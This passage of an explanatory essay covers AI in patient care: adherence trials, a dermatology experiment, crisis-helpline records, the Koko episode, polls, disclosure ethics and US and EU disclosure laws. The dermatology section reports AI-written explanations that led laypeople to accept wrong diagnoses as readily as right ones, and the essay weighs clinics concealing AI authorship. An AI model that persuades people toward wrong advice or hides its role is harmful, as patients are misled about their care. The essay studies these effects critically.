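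A trial could test accountability without deception. All patients would get the same openly automated feedback, and a randomly chosen half would also have a named clinician look at their completed exercises each week. Patients would know which group they were in. If 40% of patients finished without the clinician and 50% with one, the trial would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A positive result would suggest a way to keep some of the benefit of human care using less of clinicians' time, since checking a list of exercises is much faster than writing to each patient.

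Being watched could have the opposite effect on Maria. Someone who fears scrutiny might stop logging in after a bad week to avoid admitting she had done nothing. She might find it easier to return to a program she doesn't expect to judge her. An average benefit from accountability could therefore hide lower adherence among the patients who most fear failure.

### Following wrong advice

Higher adherence is good only if the advice is sound. Shekar and colleagues found that people were about as willing to follow inaccurate AI answers as accurate ones. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured decisions instead of willingness and varied the AI's explanations.

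Researchers showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. People judged each picture with and without the AI's answer, which was right for ten pictures and wrong for two. Some saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar pictures, or a written explanation from a language model.

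| Kind of support | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Highlighted areas | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, any drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong meant that people had switched to its answer. The explanations therefore increased agreement with wrong answers by 21.1 points, compared with 13.4 points for right ones. Part of the reason is that people already agreed with most of the right answers, so agreement with those had less room to rise. Even so, the explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice but no better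 at telling good advice from bad.

The errors were hard for a layperson to catch. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match, which is a real warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that written explanations persuaded people even when dermatologists had rated the explanations poor.

On average, people's accuracy still rose with the AI, from 69.7% to 75.8%, because the AI was right five times out of six. If people had reacted the same way to a less reliable AI, the written explanations would have done more harm than good once it was right less than about 61% of the time. Nearly all the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and detection of melanomas improved by only about one percentage point.

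The 153 primary care physicians in a second experiment were hardly misled by wrong AI answers, but they had little accuracy to lose. Their task was harder because they had to name the disease themselves, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The comparison with 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more often on the same task, is more informative. The AI also influenced the physicians. The share who followed it completely was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its answer and written explanation before making up their own minds than when they judged first.

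Laypeople who followed the AI completely had been less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%), which could mean that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But part of the link comes from the definition, because the researchers counted people as deferring if they misjudged both pictures that the AI got wrong. Less skilled people would do that more often even without the AI's influence.

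The experiment used pictures of strangers' skin, so nobody's health was at stake. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes how patients could in practice arrive convinced of a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor would have to talk them out of it as well as find the right one. In it, lead researcher Orson Xu argues that a health AI should sometimes tell people plainly not to rely on its answer.

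A tool that gives advice should therefore aim for patients to follow it in proportion to its quality. Let *p* be the share of advice that is sound, *F* the share of sound advice that patients follow and *W* the share of wrong advice that they follow. If following sound advice brings an average benefit *b* and following wrong advice an average harm *h*, then

Net benefit per patient = p × F × b − (1 − p) × W × h

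Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 patients get sound advice and 10 get wrong advice, and that one harm cancels out five benefits. A persuasive chatbot gets 80% of patients to follow its advice, whether it is sound or wrong. This produces 72 benefits and 8 harms, a net gain of 32. A more cautious chatbot tells patients when it has doubts, so 70% follow its sound advice but only 20% follow its wrong advice. This produces 63 benefits and 2 harms, a net gain of 53. The persuasive chatbot would still score higher in a trial that measured only adherence, by 80% to 65%.

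How far this applies depends on what the AI does. When a doctor has prescribed a blood-pressure tablet and the program only reminds the patient to take it, nearly all the advice is sound, so higher adherence is almost always better. When the program decides whether a mole needs a doctor's attention, some patients will get wrong advice and are better off ignoring it. Distrust caused by an AI label could protect those patients, but only if it makes them doubt wrong advice more than right advice. If the label lowered *F* and *W* equally, patients would mostly lose the benefit of a good tool.

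## Records and surveys from services in use

The people in the trials had agreed to be studied, and many were already comfortable with AI. Records of ordinary services also cover people whom no researcher recruited. They include doubts about AI that arise without prompting, and can show whether those doubts become more common over time. But ordinary services don't assign clients at random, so clients who suspect that an AI is involved may differ from others in ways that also affect how their care goes.

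### Clients who asked whether they were talking to an AI

Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations that people in crisis had with the Vandrevala Foundation's helpline in India between 31 May 2024 and 31 March 2025. Trained human counsellors conducted all of them without AI assistance, so clients who suspected that an AI was writing the messages were wrong, unless their counsellor had secretly broken the helpline's rules.

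A language model searched the conversations and found 1,157 clients (1.5%) who asked outright whether they were talking to an AI or a bot. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Suspicion was probably more common, because the search excluded vaguer questions such as "Are you real?" and could not detect doubts that clients kept to themselves.

Shah and colleagues plausibly expect suspicion to keep growing as the public gets used to AI, but the records can't rule out that different people were contacting the helpline or that counsellors had become busier. The length of conversations may matter too, because clients who write more reveal more about themselves and have more opportunities to ask. Among clients whose gender was clear from the conversation, 3.6% asked about AI, compared with 0.8% of the rest.

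In about half of the 1,157 conversations, the model found nothing in the counsellor's behaviour that could have caused the suspicion. In the others, the counsellor had usually left a question unanswered, repeated stock phrases, replied impersonally or taken a long time. Shah and colleagues point out that a counsellor might do any of these things while handling several chats at once or following a standard safety script. Many conversations also open with automated messages, so some clients may have been asking about those.

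Of the clients who asked, 250 said they wanted a human, two said they would prefer an AI, and 895 expressed no clear preference. The 250 were about a fifth of those who asked, but only 0.3% of all clients. Everyone in the records had contacted a helpline staffed by people, and those who would rather confide in a machine may have gone to a chatbot instead.

### Answering the question or avoiding it

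In 975 of the 1,157 conversations, the counsellor reassured the client, for example by saying that no AI was involved. In the other 182, the counsellor steered the client back to the original problem without addressing the doubt.

| Client's reaction | After reassurance | After avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Became less suspicious | 54.8% | 0% |
| Moved on | 27.6% | 47.8% |
| Kept pressing | 13.2% | 16.5% |
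| Ended the conversation | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| Became hostile | 1.0% | 4.4% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that reassurance led to markedly better outcomes. Clients were about nine times as likely to leave after an evasive reply as after a reassuring one. But the two sets of conversations already differed before these replies. Of the 182 evasive replies, 133 came in conversations where the model attributed the suspicion to the counsellor's failure to answer questions, compared with 76 of the 975 reassuring replies. Some clients may have left because they felt ignored, regardless of what the counsellor then said about AI.

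The classification method adds to the doubt. The model read each conversation as a whole, so it may have counted the evasion itself as the unanswered question. If a client asked and left at once, the counsellor had no chance to reassure them, and the model may have classified some of those cases as avoidance. Human raters who checked a sample agreed well on how the counsellor had responded (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) but only moderately on how the client had reacted (0.47).

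Even if avoidance caused the entire difference, reassuring all 182 clients would have prevented only about 50 people from leaving the conversation, out of nearly 76,000 over ten months. On a crisis line, 50 people matter, and answering an honest question takes almost no effort. But nobody recorded whether those who left were worse off afterwards, and the records contain no measure of symptoms.

The counsellors could also truthfully say that they were human. A service that uses AI cannot give that answer, so the records don't show how clients would react to being told truthfully that they were only partly talking to a human.

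### An AI assistant at the same helpline

On 8 March 2025 the helpline gave its counsellors an AI "copilot" that drafts replies on request. Counsellors can edit, send or discard each draft. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied its first seven months through a survey of 56 counsellors, 20 interviews, observation of live sessions and an analysis of the counsellors' edits. The suspicion rates they cite come from Shah and colleagues' data on conversations without AI help, so they are not a separate finding.

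Nine of the 56 counsellors (16.1%) mentioned that clients had asked whether they were an AI, and some of those interviewed then used the copilot less. The 16.1% can't be compared with the 1.5%, because the first is a share of counsellors and the second is a share of conversations. More than 200 counsellors used the copilot in more than 200,000 conversations, or roughly a thousand each. If 1.5% of clients asked, a typical counsellor would have heard the question about 15 times. The nine were those who brought it up in answers to open questions.

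To settle the matter, the helpline would need the suspicion rate in conversations where the counsellor used the copilot, which it could get by running the same search on its newer records. But counsellors chose when to use the copilot, and often did so when they felt stuck or overloaded, which is also when replies become slow or generic. A fair comparison would require the helpline to switch the copilot on and off at random.

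The copilot arrived in the last month of the records that Shah and colleagues studied, the month with the highest rate of suspicion. If those records include any copilot conversations, part of the final rise in suspicion reflects real use of AI.

Nearly all the counsellors (98.2%) found the copilot helpful, and 78.6% agreed that it reduced their stress. But 90% of those interviewed worried about authenticity, and one said of the drafts, "They're still not my sentences."

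The counsellors substantially rewrote 27,778 of 94,209 messages. They removed an expression of empathy from a third of the rewritten messages and added one to only 7.5%, which suggests they thought some of these expressions did not belong in a message from a person. Rubin and colleagues found that an AI label does most damage to replies that claim to share the reader's feelings, and the counsellors cut similar sentences without any label. They may also have been cutting repetition, since the most common complaint about the copilot was that it repeated itself.

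Pham and colleagues did not measure client outcomes. They cite earlier work at the helpline in which the copilot improved the quality of counselling on 23 measures, but this does not show that clients felt better.

### Koko: a famous result that may not exist

Koko is an online service where people describe a problem anonymously and other users write back with support. In October 2022 it let these helpers use replies drafted by GPT-3. Its co-founder, Rob Morris, described the test on Twitter in January 2023, after it had involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. He wrote that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times halved, but that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ..." (quoted in Edwards, *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*).

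Readers took this to mean that recipients had liked the messages until they learned how Koko had made them. The account spread widely, and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* repeated it. Many people also condemned Koko for experimenting on vulnerable users without their consent or an ethics review.

Morris then gave a different explanation in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, saying that the "people" who learned were himself and his team, who had come to find the messages formulaic. Recipients could see all along that a bot was involved, because each reply came with a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

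If that is right, the episode contains no comparison of ratings before and after disclosure. Its only figures on recipients' opinions are high ratings for messages that were already labelled, contrary to the lesson usually drawn from it. The label was vague, however, because Koko Bot also collected users' problems and passed them on, so a recipient could have thought it had only delivered the message. Even the helpers did not know that GPT-3 was writing the suggestions, according to Graber-Stiehl (2023).

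The high ratings are weak evidence too. Helpers chose when to use the AI, so they may have used it for easier posts, or those who used it may have been more conscientious. Koko did not report whether recipients' distress eased, and Morris told an interviewer that he had no official data to share (*A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users*, 2023). The case still illustrates the label effect, but the controlled experiments with labels are much better evidence for it.

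### What physicians expect

Doctors will often introduce AI to patients, and the experiments with the sham painkilling cream suggest that doctors' own expectations can affect how patients respond. For *Triadic relations in healthcare*, Faria, Goturi and colleagues (2025) emailed a survey to all 2,444 physicians at a children's hospital in Boston between October 2024 and February 2025. They received 319 usable responses (13%), and between 261 and 289 physicians answered each of the paraphrased statements below.

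| Statement about generative AI | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will help to support empathetic care | 30.5% | 35.3% | 34.3% |
| Physicians' use of it will increase patients' trust in their decisions | 24.2% | 45.9% | 29.9% |
| Physicians' use of it can strengthen the placebo effect by making patients more confident in treatment | 22.8% | 45.6% | 31.7% |
| A chatbot could produce a placebo effect without a physician | 27.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |

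Just over half of the physicians (50.8%) agreed that contact with generative AI could strengthen the nocebo effect by making patients more anxious about their treatment. That was about twice as many as those who expected a chatbot to produce placebo effects.

The wording may have widened that gap. The nocebo statement described a familiar mechanism, patient anxiety, whereas the statement about chatbots and placebos asked physicians to imagine relief with no doctor involved. Patients can also become anxious without their symptoms getting worse. The low response rate may have favoured physicians with strong views, and those who treat children deal with parents as much as with patients. The survey supports only the conclusion that many of these doctors had no settled opinion and that the others leaned towards pessimism, and it did not measure how AI affects patients.

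### What patients tell pollsters

Polls from 2026 differ widely on how Americans feel about AI in their care. A January poll of 1,007 adults for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care. In October, *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reported that one in four Americans were comfortable with their doctor using it.

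A Gallup poll in November had more favourable results. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that patients were more open to AI taking part in decisions than clinicians assumed, provided a human oversaw it. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) gives the gap as 20 percentage points. Only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable, which implies that about 56% of patients were.

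Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within weeks, so the differences between October and November probably come mostly from how the questions were worded. "Your doctor uses AI" leaves people to imagine the worst, while mentioning human oversight addresses the most obvious worry. A clinic's description of its AI may therefore affect patients' comfort as much as the AI itself does. But people who accept supervised AI in a poll may not check how closely it is supervised.

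In a June survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care, and majorities in every age, education and ethnic group agreed. 53% thought they had little or no say in whether a provider uses it. These answers don't show how patients would respond to treatment after being told that AI was used.

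In Ohio State's polls, the share of adults open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, a drop too large to be sampling error if the two samples were of similar size. Meanwhile, more people were consulting AI on their own. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports a steep rise in use within a year, especially among adults aged 45 and over, and slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care.

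It is less clear how many people do this. In the Ohio State poll, 51% of adults had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. But West Health (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 and found that only one in four had used AI for health information or advice at all. Both samples were meant to be nationally representative, so the wording or the period people were asked about must explain much of the difference. Because the results on behaviour differ this much, the polls are a weak basis for precise claims about trust.

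Openness to AI can fall while its use rises. People may welcome an AI that they consult themselves and resent one that a clinic introduces without asking them. That would fit the experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which people who had wanted an AI listener were the most satisfied with one. But the two trends may come from different people, and the polls did not follow individuals over time.

Kauttonen, Rousi and Alamäki (2025), in *Trust and Acceptance Challenges in the Adoption of AI Applications*, surveyed 1,100 Finnish adults in May 2023 about eight uses of AI in health care, from activity monitoring and mental health support to robotic surgery. Respondents' attitudes to technology predicted their trust better than the particular use did. The survey is old by the standards of AI, but it suggests that polls about AI in health care partly measure how people feel about technology in general.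 Maria could tell a pollster that she distrusts AI in medicine and still ask a chatbot about her anxiety that evening. Her clinic could not tell from either whether she would finish nine weeks of modules with AI feedback.

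## What patients should be told

Maria's clinic has to decide whether to tell her that an AI writes her feedback. If it tells her, she may expect less of the treatment, and other patients may turn it down. If it doesn't, she has no chance to object or ask for a person, and she may trust the clinic much less if she finds out later.

Doctors have faced a similar conflict over placebos. Blease points out that most medical ethicists reject deceptive placebos because they undermine trust and take decisions away from patients. With AI, patients would be deceived about who is speaking instead of what is in the pill. Placebos can work even when patients know what they are taking (open-label placebos), so honesty need not eliminate the benefit, though it might reduce it.

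One argument for honesty is that secrecy backfires. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust by an amount *c*, that discovering concealed AI lowers it by a larger amount *L*, and that a share *q* of patients find out. Concealment then preserves more trust on average only if

q × L < c

In Shaw and Bell's survey, using AI in a text chat lowered a therapist's acceptability by 2.89 points if done openly and by 4.80 if done secretly. With those figures, concealment would preserve more trust unless at least 60% of patients discovered it, and a careful clinic could probably keep the share lower. If patients really disliked open use that much, fear of discovery would not be a sufficient reason to tell them.

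### How much a notice costs

The drawback of disclosing AI use looks much smaller when people have a finished message in front of them. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023, and 1,455 members responded. They read a patient's message about a prescription refill, a side effect or a scan that might show cancer, then a reply written by physicians or GPT-3.5. The reply came with a note naming the clinician as the author, a note naming an AI, or no note. The researchers paired replies and notes at random, so some notes were false.

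On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher with the AI's replies than with the physicians', and people felt more cared for by 0.43 points. A note attributing the reply to AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a note attributing it to the clinician, and by 0.09 points compared with no note. Still, 78% of responses to messages with the AI note indicated satisfaction, compared with 82% for the clinician's note. The effects of the text and the note did not interact significantly, so openly replacing the physicians' replies with the AI's would have raised satisfaction by about 0.17 points.

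Using 0.09 in the inequality changes the answer. If finding out lowered a patient's satisfaction by a full point (an invented figure), concealment would raise average satisfaction only if fewer than 9% of patients found out.

Replies with no authorship note got about the same ratings as replies with a note naming a clinician as the author, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that sends AI-written replies without saying so leaves most of its patients falsely believing that a person wrote them.

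The note's effect did not differ significantly between a refill and a possible cancer, or by age, gender, ethnicity, education or employment. The sample may have been too small or too uniform to show such differences. Four in five respondents whose education was recorded had a degree, and all of them had volunteered to advise the health system. In a 2024 survey that Blease cites, 51% of Black adults and 44% of Hispanic adults trusted health advice from AI, compared with 29% of white adults, so a notice might well have a worse effect in some clinics than in others.

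Cavalier and colleagues also asked respondents to rank five ways of disclosing the AI. Of the 893 who answered, 33% put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." An even spread would have given each version 20%, so the preference was real but moderate. This wording never mentions AI, and if the AI drafted the message, it also names the wrong author. The ranking measured which wording people liked, and people can like a wording because it lets them keep believing what they prefer to believe. A clinic that chose its notice by popularity alone could come close to concealing the AI's role.

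### When to disclose

Cavalier and colleagues lean towards always telling patients when AI is involved. They argue that the source of information is relevant to care, and that clinicians already have more power than patients and should not add to it by hiding things. They cite ethicists who base the duty to disclose on respect for patients' autonomy, so it holds even if disclosure makes patients less satisfied.

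The best objection to disclosure comes from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby. A bare notice means little to patients, and a full account of the system's risks and workings may overwhelm them. If patients also see a notice whenever AI transcribes a visit, checks a prescription or corrects spelling, they will stop reading notices, including the one that matters. Defenders of disclosure can respond by limiting it to AI that shapes what patients hear about their health, leaving out uses such as spelling and appointments. A short notice can offer more detail to those who ask. Even patients who learn only that AI was involved can ask questions they would not otherwise have thought of.

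A narrower rule would require disclosure only when no clinician has reviewed the AI's work. On this view, patients need to know who is responsible for the message. A clinician who reads and approves a draft is responsible for it, much as a consultant is for a letter that a trainee drafted. Naming both the clinician and the AI may also bring no benefit, since Reis and colleagues found that the label "doctor and AI" lowered ratings as much as "AI" alone.

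But a reviewer may only glance at a message. In the Swedish crossed trial, the psychologist approved every AI message unchanged. The drafts may all have been good, or the check may have added little, and patients could not have known which. By contrast, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. As drafts improve, though, reviewers will have less reason to read closely, and the exemption will cover more messages as the review weakens.

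Supporters of the narrower rule can answer that review should be defined more strictly. A clinic could insert drafts with known errors and count how many its reviewers catch. That would address safety but not the false belief. If Maria thinks her therapist spent twenty minutes on her homework, part of what she values is the attention, which a psychologist does not give her by approving a draft. Whether one accepts the narrower rule depends largely on whether the clinic has led her to expect that attention.

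A clinic could also ask patients in advance how much they want to know, which Cavalier and colleagues call ethically reasonable but practically challenging. Some patients would rather not think about who drafted a message, and the other two rules make no allowance for them. But a patient who is asked "Do you want to know when an AI has written to you?" learns that an AI sometimes will, and may doubt every message from then on. She may also say no when nothing is worrying her, without imagining a message about a scan.

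The clinic can avoid much of this by telling everyone that it uses AI and what it uses it for. Patients would choose only whether to see a note on each message or a single general notice, and they could change their minds at any time, as they can about how much of a prognosis they hear. Saying nothing would not prevent doubt, since people writing to a crisis line staffed only by humans already ask whether they are talking to a bot.

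Disclosure seems to have little downside, so the most defensible of these policies is to give everyone the general notice and let them choose whether to hear the rest. The case for the narrower rule would be stronger if disclosure had a large effect on treatment results, but the Swedish trial found no sign of one.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A clinic with its own chatbot can be a provider, but a clinic that only buys access to someone else's usually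 is not.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duty but do not bind the courts. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but systems that give health advice or talk to people in distress are likely to need reminders. The system must also identify itself as AI when someone asks. The duty does not cover AI drafts that staff send after properly reviewing them, but the review must actually happen. It also does not cover diagnostic tools that only trained health professionals use, so Article 50(1) does not require doctors to tell patients about them.

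Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the "AI Omnibus", an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, but did not postpone the duty to identify chatbots. A short grace period for machine-readable marks on the output of older systems ended on 2 December 2026. National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

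California regulates the health provider instead of the developer. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), clinics, doctors' offices and health facilities that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout a chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. The law took effect on 1 January 2025 (*State Member Board Briefs*, 2025). The state's medical practice act adds no general duty to tell patients about AI, according to the Medical Board of California (2026).

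Illinois bans some uses of AI that other places only require clinics to disclose. *Public Act 104-0054* forbids companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent treatment decisions or detect emotions. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, a therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and why, and get specific consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The Act exempts public self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so whether it covers a general chatbot may depend on how the company describes the chatbot.

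Utah permits mental health chatbots, but the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires them to identify themselves as AI before a person first uses them, again after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the person asks. Suppliers may not sell users' messages or use them to target advertisements. A separate Utah law covers AI in medical and mental health advice more broadly. According to Mondaq's *New Utah AI laws change disclosure requirements and identity protections*, that law protects AI from enforcement if it identifies itself at the start and throughout, and expires on 1 July 2027.

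Texas has the widest duty of these. Its *Business and Commerce Code* requires health care providers to tell patients about AI used "in relation to" their care by the first day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. It makes no exception for human review, but the required statement, that the patient is interacting with an AI system, fits a chatbot better than a doctor who consults AI. *S.B. No. 1188* partly fills that gap by requiring practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records it creates.

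| Rule | In force since | If a clinician reviews the AI's message | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | No duty, if staff properly review and send it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | Exempt, if the reviewer is licensed or certified | Action by licensing authorities |
| Illinois, AI therapy act | 1 August 2025 | Unclear for therapeutic messages | $10,000 per violation |
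| Utah, mental health chatbots | 7 May 2025 | Covers only AI with little or no human oversight | $2,500 per violation |
| Texas, health care disclosure | 1 January 2026 | Still applies | $200,000 per violation that cannot be put right |
| Texas, diagnostic AI | 1 September 2025 | Still applies, and review is compulsory | $250,000 if the violation involves using health data for gain |

The Texas penalties are less severe than they appear. Only the attorney general can enforce the broader duty, and must first give the provider 60 days to correct the problem. A clinic that adds the missing notice in time and documents the change pays no penalty.

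Disclosure requirements for the same service differ under these rules. If a licensed psychologist properly reviews and sends Maria's AI-drafted feedback, neither Article 50(1) nor AB 3030 requires her clinic to tell her about the AI, but Texas law would. In Illinois the feedback might be unlawful because the Act limits AI to support tasks that involve no therapeutic communication, although another clause allows AI to generate treatment recommendations that a professional approves. None of the disclosure duties has an exception for patients who would rather not know, so letting patients choose in advance can add to the legal minimum but not replace it.

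More states are now restricting AI therapy chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states have continued to regulate AI despite President Trump's warning not to.

### What a notice can contain

Minimum legal disclosure requirements mostly concern whether an AI is involved. Patients deciding whether to rely on its advice need to know more, and the evidence for each additional disclosure is uneven.

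| Item | What the evidence suggests | Other reasons to include it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is involved | Ratings of messages fall slightly, with no detectable effect on symptoms in the Swedish trial | Autonomy; most patients say they want to know |
| What the AI does | Mixed: in one experiment, even administrative use lowered ratings of doctors | Patients cannot judge the relevance of "AI" without it |
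| Who reviews it | Conflicting: supervision reassures people in polls, but a joint label did not restore ratings | Someone has to answer for errors |
| How well it performs for similar patients | Indirect: laypeople could not tell good AI answers from poor ones | Informed choice |
| What it cannot do | Indirect: people often follow wrong AI advice | Safety |
| How to reach a person | Indirect: people who wanted an AI listener were less satisfied with a human one, so preferences can matter | Without it, patients cannot refuse; California requires it |
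| What happens to the data | Indirect: some people reveal more when they think no human is involved | Privacy and consent |

The evidence on the first three items mainly concerns the downsides of mentioning them, which were small in the experiments. It does not show that patients recover better because they know, so the case for telling them is mostly ethical. Telling patients about performance and limitations could at least plausibly benefit their health, because patients who know where an AI tends to fail may check its advice in those cases. The case for the items on reaching a person and on data is almost entirely ethical and legal.

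Clinics may also have to decide whether to tell patients what the AI concluded. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), asked 1,606 American adults to imagine a scan for lung cancer. Participants read either a radiologist's report alone or one that also gave an AI's reading. They rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6 and chose between another scan in six months and more detailed imaging right away.

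| What participants read | Agreement with the radiologist | Followed the radiologist's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| AI agreed with the radiologist | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| AI recommended less testing | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| AI recommended more testing | 4.01 | 47.9% |

Mentioning the AI made no difference when it agreed with the radiologist or gave a less concerning assessment. When the AI recommended more testing, the share of people who followed the radiologist's advice was about 15 percentage points lower, and people rated the radiologist as a worse provider (6.82 out of 10, against 7.45 for the radiologist alone). People who generally prefer to do everything possible reacted most strongly.

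Some of this reaction is sensible. The AI put the risk of cancer at 5% to 15% and the radiologist at 1% to 2%, and participants had no way to know which was right. Disclosing the AI's reading could save a life if it was right, but would lead to needless scans and worry if it was wrong. The participants weren't told why the radiologist disagreed, and Madanay and colleagues recommend testing ways to communicate such disagreements. A radiologist who tells a patient that an AI estimated a higher risk should presumably also explain why she overruled it.

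Performance figures need similar care. Suppose an AI answered correctly for 480 of 500 test patients, or 96%. If only 60 of them resembled Maria and the AI was right for 57, its rate for patients like her is 95%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. The percentage also doesn't show what kind of errors the AI made. Twenty slightly incomplete answers would matter much less than a few that told someone with chest pain to wait, which could be fatal.

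### A weak notice and a better one

Suppose that Maria has also started taking tablets for high blood pressure, and that her clinic offers a chat program that answers questions during the first weeks. The two notices below, and the figures in them, are invented. Here is a weak one:

> Welcome! I'm Ava, your personal care assistant. Our advanced AI gives you expert answers tailored to you, day and night. AI can make mistakes. By continuing, you accept our terms of use.

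A better notice would be longer but plainer:

> You are chatting with an AI program, not a person. It answers questions about your new blood-pressure tablets. If you faint, have chest pain, or your face or tongue swells, call 112 now. The program cannot examine you, change your dose or call for help. Nobody checks its answers before you read them. Our pharmacist, Anna Berg, reads every chat by the end of the next working day and will phone you if an answer was wrong. You can press "Nurse" at any time to talk to a nurse instead, and this will not affect your treatment. We tested the program on 500 questions from patients taking blood-pressure tablets, and pharmacists judged 480 answers correct. In three of the wrong answers, the program advised waiting when the patient needed care that day. We keep this chat in your medical record. We do not sell it or use it for advertising.

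The clinic has dropped the name Ava and the word "assistant", because a patient could take Ava for a member of staff who uses AI. The European Commission considers a vague reference to an "assistant" insufficient on its own, and the same goes for a disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions. The new first sentence should stay visible throughout the chat, as California requires, so that a patient who comes back worried doesn't have to remember it.

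The clinic has also removed the words "advanced", "expert" and "tailored to you". They might help some patients, since a sham treatment worked better when people thought it was personalised. But unless the program really adapts its advice to Maria, her higher expectations would be based on a false claim, and she might rely on its answers more than she should. The clinic can raise her hopes honestly by telling her what trials have found about the tablets.

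The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true, but it gives Maria something to worry about without helping her decide what to do. The worry itself could harm her if negative expectations can cause symptoms. The better notice instead states which symptoms need immediate care, which actions the program cannot take, and what kind of serious error testers found. The emergency advice comes before the test results because some patients will stop reading after a few lines.

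The sentence about the pharmacist accurately describes the supervision to Maria. "Reviewed by our clinical team" would sound more reassuring, but she might think someone had checked an answer before she acted on it. Naming the pharmacist also gives her someone to hold responsible, and perhaps a reason to report honestly how she is getting on. The clinic should leave the sentence out if the pharmacist does not read every chat.

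The button for a nurse lets patients refuse the program, and the promise that follows matters to those who fear that asking for a person will annoy the clinic or delay their care. A patient who fears scrutiny, as Maria does, might prefer to stay with the program, and the notice does not steer her either way. The last paragraph, which replaces a link to the terms of use, tells Maria that the pharmacist will read what she writes. She should know this beforehand because patients may reveal more to a program than they would to a pharmacist.

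The test results are the hardest part to get right. Telling patients that the service made three dangerous errors in 500 answers may frighten away some whom it would have helped, but saying only that it was "96% correct" would hide the errors that could seriously hurt them. Stating the 480 correct answers first keeps the errors in proportion. To shorten the opening screen, the clinic could move the results and the details about data one tap away, but the emergency advice, the pharmacist's role and the nurse button need to stay on it.

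The program's own answers could also cause nocebo effects. If Maria asks about dizziness, it could say that about 90 in 100 people taking the tablets do not feel dizzy and about 10 do, and that she should stand up slowly and not drive if she feels dizzy. This puts the reassuring figure first, as Blease suggests, but keeps the other one, because Maria needs to know about the risk before she drives.

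The clinic cannot be sure that the better notice works as intended. It could test this without misleading anyone by randomly assigning patients to one of two truthful versions, for example one with the test results on the first screen and one with them a tap away. It could then compare how many patients use the service, how many report side effects, how many can say afterwards who checks the answers, and how many are still taking their tablets three months later.

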